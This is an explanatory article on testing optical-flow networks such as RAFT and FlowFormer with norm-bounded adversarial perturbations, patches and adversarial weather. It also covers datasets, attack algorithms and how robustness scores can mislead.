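# Testing the robustness of optical-flow networks with bounded perturbations and adversarial weather

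## Optical flow, flow networks and adversarial attacks

Optical flow is the apparent motion of pixels between two successive frames of a video. A flow method takes the two frames and returns an arrow for each pixel, running from a point's position in the first frame to its position in the second. The best current methods are neural networks, and their developers judge them almost entirely by accuracy on a few public benchmarks. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) set out to correct this habit in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*. Robustness is a separate property from accuracy and describes how much the predicted motion shifts when the frames change slightly. One way to measure it is to use optimization to search for the change that does the most damage. The search can cover small edits to pixel values, or realistic-looking arrangements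 of snow, rain, sparks or fog.

### What a flow field is

In the notation of Huang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *FlowFormer*, a flow field is a function **f** that gives each location **x** in the first frame a two-dimensional displacement, so that the matching location in the second frame is **x** + **f**(**x**). Here are four pixels from an imaginary frame pair, with the first coordinate counted rightwards and the second downwards:

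| What the pixel shows | Position in frame 1 | Position in frame 2 | Flow vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge of a rolling ball | (10, 20) | (13, 20) | (3, 0) |
| Center of the same ball | (12, 20) | (15, 20) | (3, 0) |
| A falling leaf | (40, 8) | (39, 12) | (−1, 4) |
| A wall | (60, 30) | (60, 30) | (0, 0) |

If the camera pans, the wall also gets a nonzero vector, because flow records motion in the image, not in the world. A network that outputs (0, 0) for the leaf has an error of √17, or about 4.1 pixels, at that point. Averaging these errors over the whole image gives the average endpoint error (AEE), the usual measure of distance between two flow fields.

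Optical flow is usually an input to other software, which uses it to recognize actions, fill in missing parts of a video, sharpen footage or create in-between frames. Engineers also use it in robot navigation, medical imaging and automated driving. An error in the flow can therefore cause a different kind of error in the software that uses it.

Classical methods compute optical flow by assuming that a point keeps its brightness as it moves and finding the displacements that best satisfy this assumption. They also require neighboring vectors to agree, because brightness alone often underdetermines the answer. In the aperture problem, for example, a viewer watching a long straight edge through a small hole can tell how fast it moves perpendicular to its length but not whether it also slides along its length. Any flow method has to resolve this ambiguity using information from elsewhere in the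 image, so a disturbance in one place can affect the estimates in another.

### How the networks find matches

The oldest family uses an encoder-decoder design, in which an encoder compresses the frames into coarse feature maps and a decoder expands these into a flow field. FlowNetC, an early example, also has a correlation layer that compares the features of the two frames. FlowNet2 stacks several such networks and combines their output with that of another network specialized in small motions. FlowNet2 has 162 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million in SpyNet, according to *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019).

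SpyNet is a pyramid network, which estimates motion from coarse to fine. It starts with heavily shrunken frames, where a displacement of 40 pixels might be only two or three. At each finer level, it warps one frame by the estimate so far and predicts the remaining motion. PWC-Net, another pyramid network, warps learned features instead of the images themselves. Pyramid networks are known to struggle with small, fast objects, which can vanish at the coarse level and are then hard to recover at finer levels.

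RAFT, from 2020, avoids this with a full cost volume, a table of visual similarities between locations in the first frame and locations in the second. PWC-Net computes only local pieces of this table, while RAFT compares every location in the first frame with every location in the second, which gives a four-dimensional array of size H × W × H × W. At one-eighth of the image resolution, a frame of 1024 × 436 pixels becomes a grid of roughly 128 × 55, and the volume holds nearly 50 million similarities. RAFT starts with a flow of zero everywhere, looks up the similarities in a window around the location each vector currently points to, predicts a correction, and repeats. GMA keeps this recurrent scheme and adds motion features gathered from the whole image, mainly to help with points that are hidden in the second frame.

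FlowFormer uses a transformer, an attention-based design that first succeeded in language processing. It also builds the four-dimensional cost volume, then compresses each pixel's map of similarities into a few vectors, called tokens. It passes information between tokens, both within one pixel's map and across pixels, and decodes the result by repeated correction, much as RAFT does. An earlier transformer, Perceiver IO, worked on pixels directly, without a cost volume, and according to Huang and colleagues needed about 80 times as many training examples.

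Current comparisons often include two later designs, SEA-RAFT (2024) and GMFlow+. SEA-RAFT is a streamlined RAFT that predicts an initial flow directly, so it needs fewer correction steps. GMFlow+ treats flow as global matching, comparing transformer features across the entire second frame before refining the result.

These names all refer to architectures, but an attack targets a checkpoint, which is one trained set of weights. Two checkpoints of the same architecture can react differently because their training data differed.

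### Sintel, KITTI 2015 and Spring

No sensor measures optical flow directly, and nobody can label a vector for every pixel by hand. Dataset builders have therefore either rendered artificial scenes, where each point's motion is known from the software, or reconstructed the motion in real footage from other measurements.

Butler, Wulff and colleagues (2012), in *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation*, rendered the Sintel dataset from an open-source animated film in three versions of increasing difficulty. The albedo pass has flat, unshaded surfaces. The clean pass adds lighting and reflections, and the final pass adds motion blur, defocus and atmospheric effects. They also compared Sintel's image and motion statistics with those of similar clips from real films and videos, and found them close enough to call Sintel a reasonable proxy. Mehl, Schmalfuss and colleagues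 (2023), in *Spring*, rendered a dataset of the same name from a newer open film. It has far more frames than Sintel, full-HD images and much finer detail, such as grass and hair.

In *Object Scene Flow for Autonomous Vehicles*, Menze and Geiger built KITTI 2015 from 400 real driving scenes recorded by a car with cameras and a laser scanner. For the static surroundings, they combined seven laser scans and compensated for the car's own movement. For moving vehicles, they fitted 3D computer models, chosen from a set of 16, to the laser points, using five to ten hand-marked correspondences per vehicle. They masked out pedestrians and cyclists, whose bodies do not move rigidly. The resulting flow is semi-dense and, by their own estimate, accurate to about 3 pixels in most places. For this reason, KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* counts a flow vector as correct if its error is less than 3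 pixels or less than 5%.

| Dataset | Origin | Training and test data | Depth and camera poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel | Rendered | 1,064 and 564 frames, 1024 × 436 pixels | Published for the training sequences |
| KITTI 2015 | Real driving | 200 and 200 scenes, about 0.5 megapixels | Semi-dense disparity; users must fill in depth and estimate poses |
| Spring | Rendered | 5,000 and 1,000 stereo frames, 1920 × 1080 pixels | Depth and camera data saved at rendering |

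The last column matters a great deal for weather but hardly at all to someone who only edits pixel values. A renderer needs a depth map and the camera's pose in both frames to hide snowflakes behind nearer objects, make flakes close to the lens fall farther in the image, and shift them when the camera turns. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) therefore ran their main weather experiments in *Distracting Downpour* on Sintel. To put snow into KITTI, they had to interpolate the depth maps and estimate the camera poses from the rigid parts of the scene. MPI Sintel corrected faulty camera matrices in its depth archive in March 2015, so anyone with an older copy should download it again.

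### Perturbations, access and norms

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input optimized to disturb a network's output. For optical flow, the input is a pair of frames $I_t$ and $I_{t+1}$ with color values scaled between 0 and 1. The attacker adds $\delta_t$ to the first frame and $\delta_{t+1}$ to the second, keeping every sum between 0 and 1 so that both frames remain valid images. The flow predicted for the original pair is the clean prediction, and the flow predicted for the altered pair is the attacked prediction.

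In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the output the desired way. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. In the flow literature, "black-box" nearly always refers to a transfer attack, in which someone optimizes a perturbation on one network and then tries it on a different one. The term is sometimes used loosely. Ranjan and colleagues optimized a "black-box" patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and reported results for seven methods, including those two, for which the test was not strictly black-box.

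An untargeted attack tries to move the prediction away from its original value in whatever direction is easiest. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular output, the target flow, which is often zero motion everywhere. Schmalfuss and colleagues prefer targeted attacks for strong tests because an attacker who could run one for every possible target and keep the most damaging result would also have the best untargeted attack. Trying every target is feasible for a classifier with ten labels, but flow fields form a continuum, so in practice a tester picks one or two targets and accepts that another might have done more harm.

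A limit on the size of the perturbation makes the test meaningful, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace the frames. The two usual measures of size are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

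where *i* runs over every color value in both frames. If only two values change, one by 0.03 and the other by −0.04, the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04. (The L0 "norm", which simply counts the changed entries, would be 2.)

The L2 norm of a uniform change to an image grows with the number of pixels, so a fixed L2 limit would be stricter for large images. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore set the limit at $\varepsilon_2\sqrt{2IC}$, with *I* pixels and *C* color channels per frame, so that $\varepsilon_2$ bounds the root-mean-square change per color value. For a pair of Sintel frames and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.005$, the limit is about 8.2. An attacker can reach it by changing all 2.7 million color values by 0.005, a little over one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or by changing about 67 values by the full range. An L-infinity limit of 0.005 allows only the first. Every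 perturbation within an L-infinity limit is also within the scaled L2 limit for the same number, but the reverse is not true, so the L2 limit gives an attacker more freedom.

### A worst case need not be a practicable attack

Ranjan and colleagues made the first attack on flow networks. They optimized a small circular patch that an adversary could stick on a real windshield or traffic sign. The patch had to work anywhere in the image, when rotated by up to 10 degrees in either direction and when scaled up or down by up to 5%. For training, they compared the network's prediction on each attacked frame with its prediction on the clean frame. This didn't require annotations, which only 200 KITTI frames had, so they could use about 32,000 unlabeled ones.

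The error figures in this work come from patches pasted digitally into KITTI 2015 frames, although people remember it for its printed patches. With a patch covering 0.1% of the image, FlowNetC's error against the ground truth doubled from 14.56 to 29.07 pixels; at 4.8% of the image, it reached 95.32 pixels. In a separate demonstration, the team printed the patch they had optimized on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, filmed it in a scene, and saw the output of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 degrade. This shows that a printed patch can work, but a demonstration on two networks with no error figures is little evidence of how often it would.

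The patch is of limited use for measuring robustness because it barely affects many networks. Even the largest patch raised SpyNet's error by only 4% and PWC-Net's by 13%. More recent architectures seem similarly resistant. In the KITTI scene illustrated in *Detection Defenses* (2023), RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer correctly assign zero motion to the patch, as they would to any object at rest relative to the camera, and the flow around it hardly changes. Only FlowNetC's flow deteriorates across the entire field. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021), Schrodi, Saikia and Brox traced the patch's success to the aperture problem and found that the damage depends heavily on the image and the patch's position in it.

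This does not show that RAFT is robust, because an attack can also fail when its search is poor. The worst case depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function can produce. Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard for neural networks and infeasible at realistic sizes, but each perturbation an attacker finds gives a lower bound on it. For example, if an attack shifts the flow by half a pixel on average, the worst case under the same perturbation limit is at least half a pixel, but it might be ten. Attack results are therefore lower bounds on vulnerability, which can be tightened by searching harder and with fewer restrictions.

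The requirements that made the patch usable on a street (one connected shape, fixed in advance, effective at any position) are restrictions of this kind. Schmalfuss and colleagues dropped them. Their Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) can alter any pixel in either frame and tailor the change to a single frame pair, subject only to the L2 limit. I-FGSM, a method that Schrodi, Saikia and Brox adapted from image classification, has the same freedom under an L-infinity limit. Neither is very practical for a real attacker, who would need access to the network's weights and would have to intercept the frames between camera and network and alter them almost imperceptibly. Someone with that much access to a car has simpler ways to cause harm.

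Adversarial weather is no more practicable than a norm-bounded attack, since nobody can arrange snowflakes in the air, and Schmalfuss and colleagues say they do not aim to threaten real systems. Instead of applying a norm limit, they require the altered frames to look like weather, with particles that move consistently through the 3D scene. They therefore search for bad cases among images that a camera might conceivably record, whereas norm-bounded attacks search among images that differ very little from the originals, whether or not any camera would produce them.

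## Scoring an attack when the output is a field of vectors

An image classifier picks one label from a finite list, so an attack on it either changes the label or fails. Testers can then rank attacks by how little of the image they had to alter. The earliest formulation looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes a classifier *C* give a chosen wrong label *t* to an image *x*:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t$$

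Flow networks have no counterpart to the condition on the right. If a network returns (3.1, 0) where it used to return (3, 0), its prediction has changed but not flipped. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that requiring every vector to match the target exactly would take a much larger perturbation, and that a given network may be unable to output a given field at all. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, note that pixel-wise regression in general has "no absolute measure of correctness". The lack of such a measure also rules out some attacks. SegPGD, which attacks networks that assign a class to each pixel, weights the pixels it has already flipped differently from the rest, and the pixels in a flow field can't be divided this way.

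With a threshold, each attack could again be scored as a success or a failure, though any threshold would be arbitrary. Ranjan and colleagues define a successful attack as one that moves the output by more than some large constant *E*, but they report average errors rather than counts of successes.

Schmalfuss and colleagues turn the classification problem around. They fix the size of the perturbation and ask how close to the target the attacker can get:

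$$\min_{\delta_t,\,\delta_{t+1}}\ \mathcal{L}(\check f, f^t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_t,\delta_{t+1}\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\check f$ is the attacked prediction, $f^t$ is the target flow, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the distance between them. Success is a matter of degree, and the tester can state it in pixels.

### Three distances from one attacked prediction

For two flow fields *a* and *b* with *N* pixels, the average endpoint error is

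$$\mathrm{AEE}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|a_i-b_i\|_2$$

The formula doesn't specify which two fields to compare, and the flow literature has used three different reference fields for the attacked prediction.

For example, if a pixel's true motion is (9, 1) and the network predicts (10, 0) on the original frames, the error is √2, or 1.41 pixels. An attacker who wants zero motion changes the prediction to (2, 1).

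| Quantity | Reference field | At this pixel | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack strength | Target flow, (0, 0) | √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 | A strong attack |
| Robustness score | Clean prediction, (10, 0) | √(8² + 1²) = 8.06 | A robust network |
| Error under attack | Ground truth, (9, 1) | √(7² + 0²) = 7.00 | An accurate network, despite the attack |

Two of these names are easy to misread. A large "attack strength" value means the attack is weak, and a high "adversarial robustness" value means the network is fragile.

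At this pixel, the prediction moved by 8.06 pixels, but the error rose by only 5.59, from 1.41 to 7.00. The clean prediction had overshot the true motion, so the first part of the move brought it closer to the truth. In general, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\mathrm{AEE}(\check f,f^*)-\mathrm{AEE}(f,f^*)\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{AEE}(\check f,f)$$

where $f$ is the clean prediction and $f^*$ the ground truth. An attack can't raise the error by more than the robustness score, but it can raise it by less, or lower it. Had the attacker pushed the pixel to (8, 2) instead, the prediction would have moved by 2.83 pixels and its error would still be 1.41.

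### Should a robustness test use ground truth?

Schmalfuss and colleagues leave ground truth out of their robustness score for two reasons. First, comparing with ground truth measures accuracy, which they want to report separately because accuracy and robustness probably hinder each other. Second, altered frames have a different ground truth from the originals, and for attacks on the whole image that ground truth is unknown.

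The first reason seems stronger. The weight of the second depends on the attack. When an attacker shifts color values by a step or two out of 255, the objects in the scene still move as before, so a tester could reasonably keep the old labels. A pasted patch is a new object with its own motion, so the labels beneath it become wrong. Rendered snow is harder still, because a tester has to decide whether the correct answer at a flake is the motion of the flake or of the wall behind it.

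For patches, testers have usually filled in the missing labels themselves. If the patch sits at the same place in both frames, its motion is zero, so they write zero into the ground truth there. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox did this in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, where they tested a circular patch of fine black and white stripes, hand-drawn rather than optimized, at a grid of positions in each KITTI image. RAFT's error was 5.86 pixels without the patch and 5.17 with the largest patch at its median position, so the attack appeared to make RAFT more accurate. SpyNet's error also fell, from 24.26 to 22.20, and PWC-Net's fell from 12.55 to 11.42.

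Much of this improvement probably comes from the scoring. The patch replaces pixels that the network may have gotten wrong with pixels whose true flow is zero, which the network often predicts correctly. The patch covers 4.8% of the image. At RAFT's average error, that would explain about 0.28 pixels of the observed 0.69-pixel drop. The rest may come from KITTI's sparse labels, since the patch can cover a larger share of the scored pixels than of the image. At the worst position in the grid, the same patch raised RAFT's error to 8.96.

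*Detection Defenses* avoids the problem by excluding the pixels under the patch and averaging the distance between clean and attacked predictions over the rest. It separately reports the error against ground truth on unattacked frames. When a defense is used, both predictions come from the defended network, so any damage the defense does to the flow on clean frames is counted in the ground-truth error and not in the robustness score. *RobustSpring* (2025) also compares predictions on clean and altered frames, using 20 ordinary image corruptions.

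Comparing predictions from before and after an attack is also practical because it needs no labels. Benchmarks such as Sintel and KITTI withhold the ground truth for their test frames, so outsiders can compute a robustness score on those frames but not an error under attack. Agnihotri and colleagues list the need for ground truth as a limitation of untargeted attacks that push predictions away from it. A targeted attack needs only the frames and a target.

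Errors against ground truth are still worth reporting alongside the robustness score. Suppose network A has a clean error of 2 pixels and a robustness score of 5, while network B has a clean error of 10 and a robustness score of 1. B is more robust because its score is lower. But by the inequality above, A's error under attack is at most 7 and B's is at least 9, so A is the better choice for anyone using the output, even under attack.

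Measuring error against ground truth can also reveal mistakes in the test. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox discovered that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the inputs of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how the networks' developers scaled them in training. With the correct scaling, FlowNetC's clean error fell from 14.52 to 11.50 pixels, and its worst-case error under the largest patch fell from 197.00 to 51.99. For FlowNet2, the worst-case error fell from 43.14 to 13.36. FlowNetC remained vulnerable, as originally reported, but much of the apparent damage came from the preprocessing. A suspiciously high clean error can reveal such a mistake, but a robustness score alone can't, because it only compares the network's prediction under attack with its own clean prediction, even if the network is badly configured.

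Ranjan and colleagues also reported the damage as a percentage of the clean error. For a patch 102 pixels across, the error rose by 466% for FlowNetC and 5% for SpyNet. That difference is large in any unit, but percentages make accurate networks look more vulnerable. One extra pixel of error is 17% of RAFT's clean error of 5.86 and only 4% of SpyNet's 24.26.

### Zero, negated and arbitrary targets

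Ranjan and colleagues targeted the negated flow, $f^t=-f$, which reverses every vector in the network's original prediction $f$. Schmalfuss and colleagues proposed the zero flow, $f^t=0$, which erases all motion. Unlike the negated flow, the zero flow is the same target for every frame pair and every network. This makes it convenient for universal perturbations, which have to work on many images at once.

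A tester can also choose a target field unrelated to the scene. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox made networks output the flow of a different KITTI scene, and a flow field in the shape of the number 42. Schmalfuss and colleagues used PCFA with a generous bound of $\varepsilon_2=0.1$ to induce a flow field taken from a Sintel sequence. These demonstrations show how much control an attacker has, but they are less useful for scoring. How close the attack gets to the target depends mainly on how far the target was from the clean prediction, so even a weak attack can score well if the target happens to resemble the clean flow.

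The same dependence affects comparisons between zero and negated targets. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT on the KITTI test frames with both, at $\varepsilon_2=0.005$:

| RAFT on KITTI, in pixels | Zero target | Negated target |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target before the attack | 32.37 | 64.74 |
| Distance to target after the attack (attack strength) | 3.54 | 18.84 |
| Share of the distance covered | 89% | 71% |
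| Robustness score | 29.31 | 47.99 |

The figure of 32.37 is the average length of RAFT's clean flow vectors, and it comes from a failed run. The attack used a loss based on the angle between two vectors. That angle is undefined when the target vector has length zero, so the perturbation never changed and the attacked prediction was identical to the clean one. The distance from each clean vector to its negated target is twice the vector's length, so the average distance is 64.74.

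The zero-target attack looks five times better when judged by attack strength, but the negated-target attack moved the flow farther, with a robustness score of 48 pixels on average instead of 29. A tester who ran only the zero-target attack would report a robustness score of 29.31 for RAFT, although perturbations under the same bound can shift its output at least 1.6 times as far.

Zero flow and the negative of the clean prediction are not useful targets when both the scene and the camera are still. An accurate clean prediction is then zero everywhere, so it already matches both targets. Testing whether small perturbations can make a network predict motion in a still scene would require an arbitrary nonzero target.

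### The ceiling under a zero target

With a zero target, the two scores are tied together. Write *M* for the mean length of the clean flow vectors, *S* for the attack strength (which is now the mean length of the attacked vectors) and *R* for the robustness score. At each pixel, the clean vector, the attacked vector and the difference between them form a triangle, so

$$\|f_i\|-\|\check f_i\|\ \le\ \|\check f_i-f_i\|\ \le\ \|f_i\|+\|\check f_i\|$$

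and averaging over all pixels gives

$$M-S\ \le\ R\ \le\ M+S$$

For RAFT on KITTI, *M* is 32.37 and *S* is 3.54, so the robustness score must lie between *M* − *S* = 28.83 and *M* + *S* = 35.91. The measured score, 29.31, is close to the lower bound. A pixel's score equals its lower bound when the attack shortens its vector without turning it, so RAFT's remaining flow must have pointed mostly in the original direction.

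As the attack improves, *S* shrinks toward zero and both ends of the range approach *M*, the mean length of the clean flow. The robustness score therefore levels off near *M*, and a perfect zero-flow attack produces exactly *M*, regardless of the network's other properties. Suppose an attack leaves an average of 1 pixel of motion in each of two scenes, one with a mean flow of 5 pixels and the other with a mean flow of 40. The slow scene scores between 4 and 6 and the fast one between 39 and 41, even though the network failed just as completely in both.

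A zero-target score from KITTI therefore isn't comparable with one from a dataset with smaller motions unless the mean clean flow appears next to it. Even on a single dataset, the ceiling depends on each network's predictions, so a network that systematically underestimates motion has a lower ceiling than an accurate one. Dividing *R* by *M* is a simple remedy. For RAFT on KITTI, this gives 0.91, which is close to complete erasure of the flow.

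The ceiling can also hide differences between attacks. In supplementary experiments, Schmalfuss and colleagues found that I-FGSM and PCFA had similar robustness scores at bounds of 0.01 and above, although I-FGSM's attacked predictions were farther from zero. They explain that PCFA had mostly reached the zero flow at these bounds and couldn't move the prediction any closer. I-FGSM had moved the flow about as far from the clean prediction, but not in the intended direction.

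### How a single score misleads

A network that ignores its input and always returns zero motion has a robustness score of 0 under every attack, the best possible value. Its attack strength under a zero target is also 0, which is the best possible value for the attacker, even though the attack has changed nothing. Only the comparison with ground truth reveals the problem, since the network's error equals the mean length of the true motion. The example is artificial, but ordinary engineering could produce a milder version. A network that responds weakly to its input will tend to look robust, and may be inaccurate for the same reason.

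The scores conflicted in experiments on RAFT with a negated target. One version of the attack used cosine similarity, the angle-based loss from the earlier patch attack, and kept the frames valid by clipping color values outside the permitted range. It achieved a robustness score of 81.35, the highest among all the losses and targets compared. Yet the attacked flow's distance to the target was 129.44, twice what it had been before the attack. For the distance to grow that much, RAFT's flow vectors must have reached an average length of at least 97 pixels (129.44 − 32.37), about three times their original length. The loss depends only on angles, so it did not penalize this growth.

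Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute the high score to an attack that did not converge. They are right about the attack, which ended up much farther from its target than it began. But RAFT's output still moved by 81 pixels on average, so if the perturbations stayed within the bound, the worst case is at least that large. Neither of the successful attacks had shown this.

Attack strength is therefore suited to comparing attacks that share a target, a norm and a bound. The robustness score is suited to comparing networks, provided that attack strength has also been checked to confirm that the attack worked equally well on each. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the optimizer got stuck.

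### Comparing networks at the same input change

People have used the word robustness for several properties of flow methods. Early work studied noise, outliers and changes in lighting, and the Robust Vision Challenge, a competition, tests whether a method stays accurate across datasets. Schmalfuss and colleagues base their score on the Lipschitz constant instead, which for a network *F* and frame pairs *I* is the largest possible value of

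$$\frac{\mathrm{AEE}\big(F(I+\delta),\,F(I)\big)}{\|\delta\|}$$

A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that small input changes cause only small output changes. Proving this guarantee requires an upper bound on the constant, which has to be derived separately for each architecture and is difficult for designs as varied as current flow networks. An attack gives only a lower bound, which is the ratio of output change to input change that it achieves. Neither change is measured against ground truth, so the robustness score doesn't depend on it.

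A shift in the output means little unless we know how much the input changed. A shift of 10 pixels is alarming if the frames changed by 0.5% of the color range, but not if they changed by half of it. Testers therefore give every network the same perturbation bound and compare only the output shifts.

Dividing each score by its bound doesn't reliably correct for unequal bounds, because of the zero-target ceiling. At $\varepsilon_2=0.005$, RAFT's score of 29.31 corresponds to a ratio of about 5,900 pixels per full color range. At ten times the bound, PCFA erases nearly all of the motion, so the score can't be much above 32 and the ratio drops to about 650. This ninefold drop occurs because the attack has almost no motion left to remove, not because RAFT is more robust.

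Comparing different kinds of perturbation is harder still. Schmalfuss and colleagues wanted to compare their attack, PCFA, with the patch of Ranjan and colleagues, which has a limit on its area but none on its colors. A patch 102 pixels across covers about 8,171 pixels, or 1.75% of a typical KITTI frame. They assumed that it changes those pixels by an average of 3% to 30% of the color range. If the change is spread evenly over the patch, its root-mean-square value over the whole frame is √0.0175 times that, or 0.40% to 3.97%. They gave PCFA a bound of 0.50%, near the low end, so if the comparison favors either attack, it probably favors the patch. But the estimate spans a factor of ten and depends on a guess about the colors, so small differences between the two attacks would not be meaningful.

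### What an average hides

AEE combines the size of the errors and how much of the image they cover into one number. An attack that shifts every vector in an image by 4 pixels gives an AEE of 4, and so does one that shifts 4% of the vectors by 100 pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

KITTI's outlier percentage separates these cases. It is the share of vectors that miss both of KITTI's tolerances, 3 pixels and 5% of the true length:

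$$\text{outliers}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[e_i\ge 3\ \text{ and }\ e_i\ge 0.05\,\|f^*_i\|\big]$$

where $e_i$ is the error against ground truth at pixel *i* and *N* counts only the labeled pixels. If the clean predictions were perfect and no true vector was longer than 80 pixels, the first attack would produce 100% outliers and the second 4%. The pixel with true motion (9, 1) goes from correct, with an error of 1.41, to an outlier, with an error of 7.00.

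The outlier percentage is the closest flow metric to "misclassified or not", and it has the weaknesses of any threshold. An attack that shifts every vector by 2.9 pixels can leave the percentage at zero, and a 300-pixel error counts the same as a 5-pixel error if both make the vector an outlier. The percentage also needs ground truth, which causes difficulties when frames have been altered.

Agnihotri and colleagues instead plotted the whole distribution of distances to the target, as the share of pixels within each distance. They attacked RAFT on KITTI with a target of zero flow. Their attack, CosPGD, gives more weight to pixels that are still poorly aligned with the target. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack from image classification that weights all pixels equally. After 40 steps, CosPGD had brought the flow close to zero at more pixels than PGD had,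 and left fewer pixels far from it. In one scene, the outlines of a moving car and a tree were still visible in the flow after PGD but not after CosPGD. PGD's average distance to the target was also higher, but one could not tell from the average that whole objects had survived.

The location of the damage can matter more than the amount. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022) describes attacks on the flow of one category of object, mainly vehicles, with a penalty on changes elsewhere. It reports the endpoint error on the targeted objects separately from the error on the rest of the image. As the penalty's weight increases, the off-target error falls and then levels off, while the attack on the objects first becomes more effective and later weakens. A single average over the image would mix these two trends. It could also make a successful attack look harmless. If a car fills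 2% of the frame and the attack shifts only the car's flow, by 30 pixels, the AEE over the whole image is 0.6 pixels.

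## Running norm-bounded attacks on a frame pair

To get an attacked prediction, a tester searches for the perturbation that brings the flow closest to the target without exceeding the bound. A pair of 1242 × 375 pixel KITTI frames has about 2.8 million color values, and the perturbation may change all of them, so random trial and error is impractical. The usual attacks use gradients instead. One forward pass through the network gives the current flow and its distance from the target, and one backward pass gives the derivative of that distance with respect to every color value. The attacks differ in how they use these derivatives and how they enforce the bound.

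### Fixed steps: I-FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each derivative. If raising a color value would increase the distance to the target, FGSM lowers that value by the full bound $\varepsilon_\infty$; otherwise it raises it by the same amount. This step would be optimal if the network responded linearly, because an L-infinity limit bounds each value separately, so changing one value by less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

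Flow networks are far from linear, so I-FGSM divides the move into *N* smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Schmalfuss and colleagues write the version by Schrodi, Saikia and Brox as

$$\delta_z^{(n+1)}=\delta_z^{(n)}-\frac{\varepsilon_\infty}{N}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(\check f,f^t)\big),\qquad z=t,\,t+1$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the perturbed frame. *N* steps of this size can't add up to more than $\varepsilon_\infty$, so the bound holds automatically. With a bound of 0.005 and ten steps, each step is 0.0005, or about an eighth of a level on the scale from 0 to 255. A color value whose derivative keeps the same sign throughout ends exactly at the bound. If the sign is reversed in three of the ten steps, the value ends only four steps from where it started, at 0.002, and the rest of its allowance goes unused.

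Schmalfuss and colleagues object to this built-in stopping point. The search ends as soon as it could reach the bound, so the attacker cannot rearrange the perturbation once it gets there. This weakens the attack, because the strongest perturbations usually use the full bound.

### Steps with a projection: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) separates the step size α from the bound. After each step, it clips every entry of the perturbation back to the allowed interval:

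$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon_\infty,\ \varepsilon_\infty]}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla\mathcal{L})\big)$$

The attack then clips the perturbed frames to the valid color range. For an L2 bound, the projection scales down the whole perturbation whenever its norm exceeds the bound. An untargeted attack uses a plus sign in the update step to move the predicted flow away from a reference flow.

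Because of the projection, the attacker can take as many steps as the computing budget allows. Agnihotri and colleagues use a bound of about 8/255, or 0.031, and a step size of 0.01. The perturbation of a color value can therefore grow from zero to the bound in four steps, which leaves 36 steps of a 40-step run to revise it. They also start from random noise within the bound instead of from the clean frames. I-FGSM is the special case of PGD that starts at zero and uses steps of $\varepsilon_\infty/N$, so the projection onto the bound never changes the perturbation.

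### PCFA's bound in familiar units

PCFA limits the joint L2 norm of both perturbations to $\varepsilon_2\sqrt{2IC}$. For the KITTI pair, *I* = 1242 × 375 = 465,750 pixels and *C* = 3 color channels. The two frames have 2*IC* = 2,794,500 color values, and the square root of this number is about 1,672. At $\varepsilon_2=0.005$, the joint norm is at most 8.36. A perturbation at this limit has a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per color value, or about 1.3 levels out of 255.

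Schmalfuss and colleagues describe $\varepsilon_2$ as the average distortion per pixel, which is exact only if every value changes by the same amount. With the same norm, an attacker who alters a tenth of the values can change each by √10 × 0.005, or about 4 levels, so the average change over both frames is 0.4 levels.

| $\varepsilon_2$ | Largest joint norm, KITTI pair | Root-mean-square change, levels of 255 | Penalty weight μ |
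|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.67 | 0.26 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.005 | 8.36 | 1.28 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 2.55 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 83.6 | 12.75 | 50,000 |

These are the five bounds that Schmalfuss and colleagues tested, with the penalty weights they chose for each. Saving an attacked frame as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds each value to a whole level, so fractions of a level are kept only while the frames are stored as decimal numbers. At a bound of 0.0005, rounding would erase a perturbation spread evenly over the frames. A tester should therefore pass the perturbed frames directly to the network, or round them deliberately and report the score after rounding.

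### The exact penalty and L-BFGS

PCFA enforces its bound with a penalty instead of a projection. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\check f,f^t)+\mu\,\max\big(0,\ \|\delta\|_2-\hat\varepsilon_2\big)$$

where δ stands for both perturbations together and $\hat\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_2\sqrt{2IC}$. Inside the bound, the penalty is zero and the optimizer only has to reduce the distance to the target. Outside it, each unit of excess norm costs μ. Suppose that leaving the bound reduces the loss by at most 50 per unit of norm. Any μ above 50 then makes the excursion a net loss, so the best perturbation lies within the bound. Optimization textbooks call such a penalty "exact" because a finite weight is enough.

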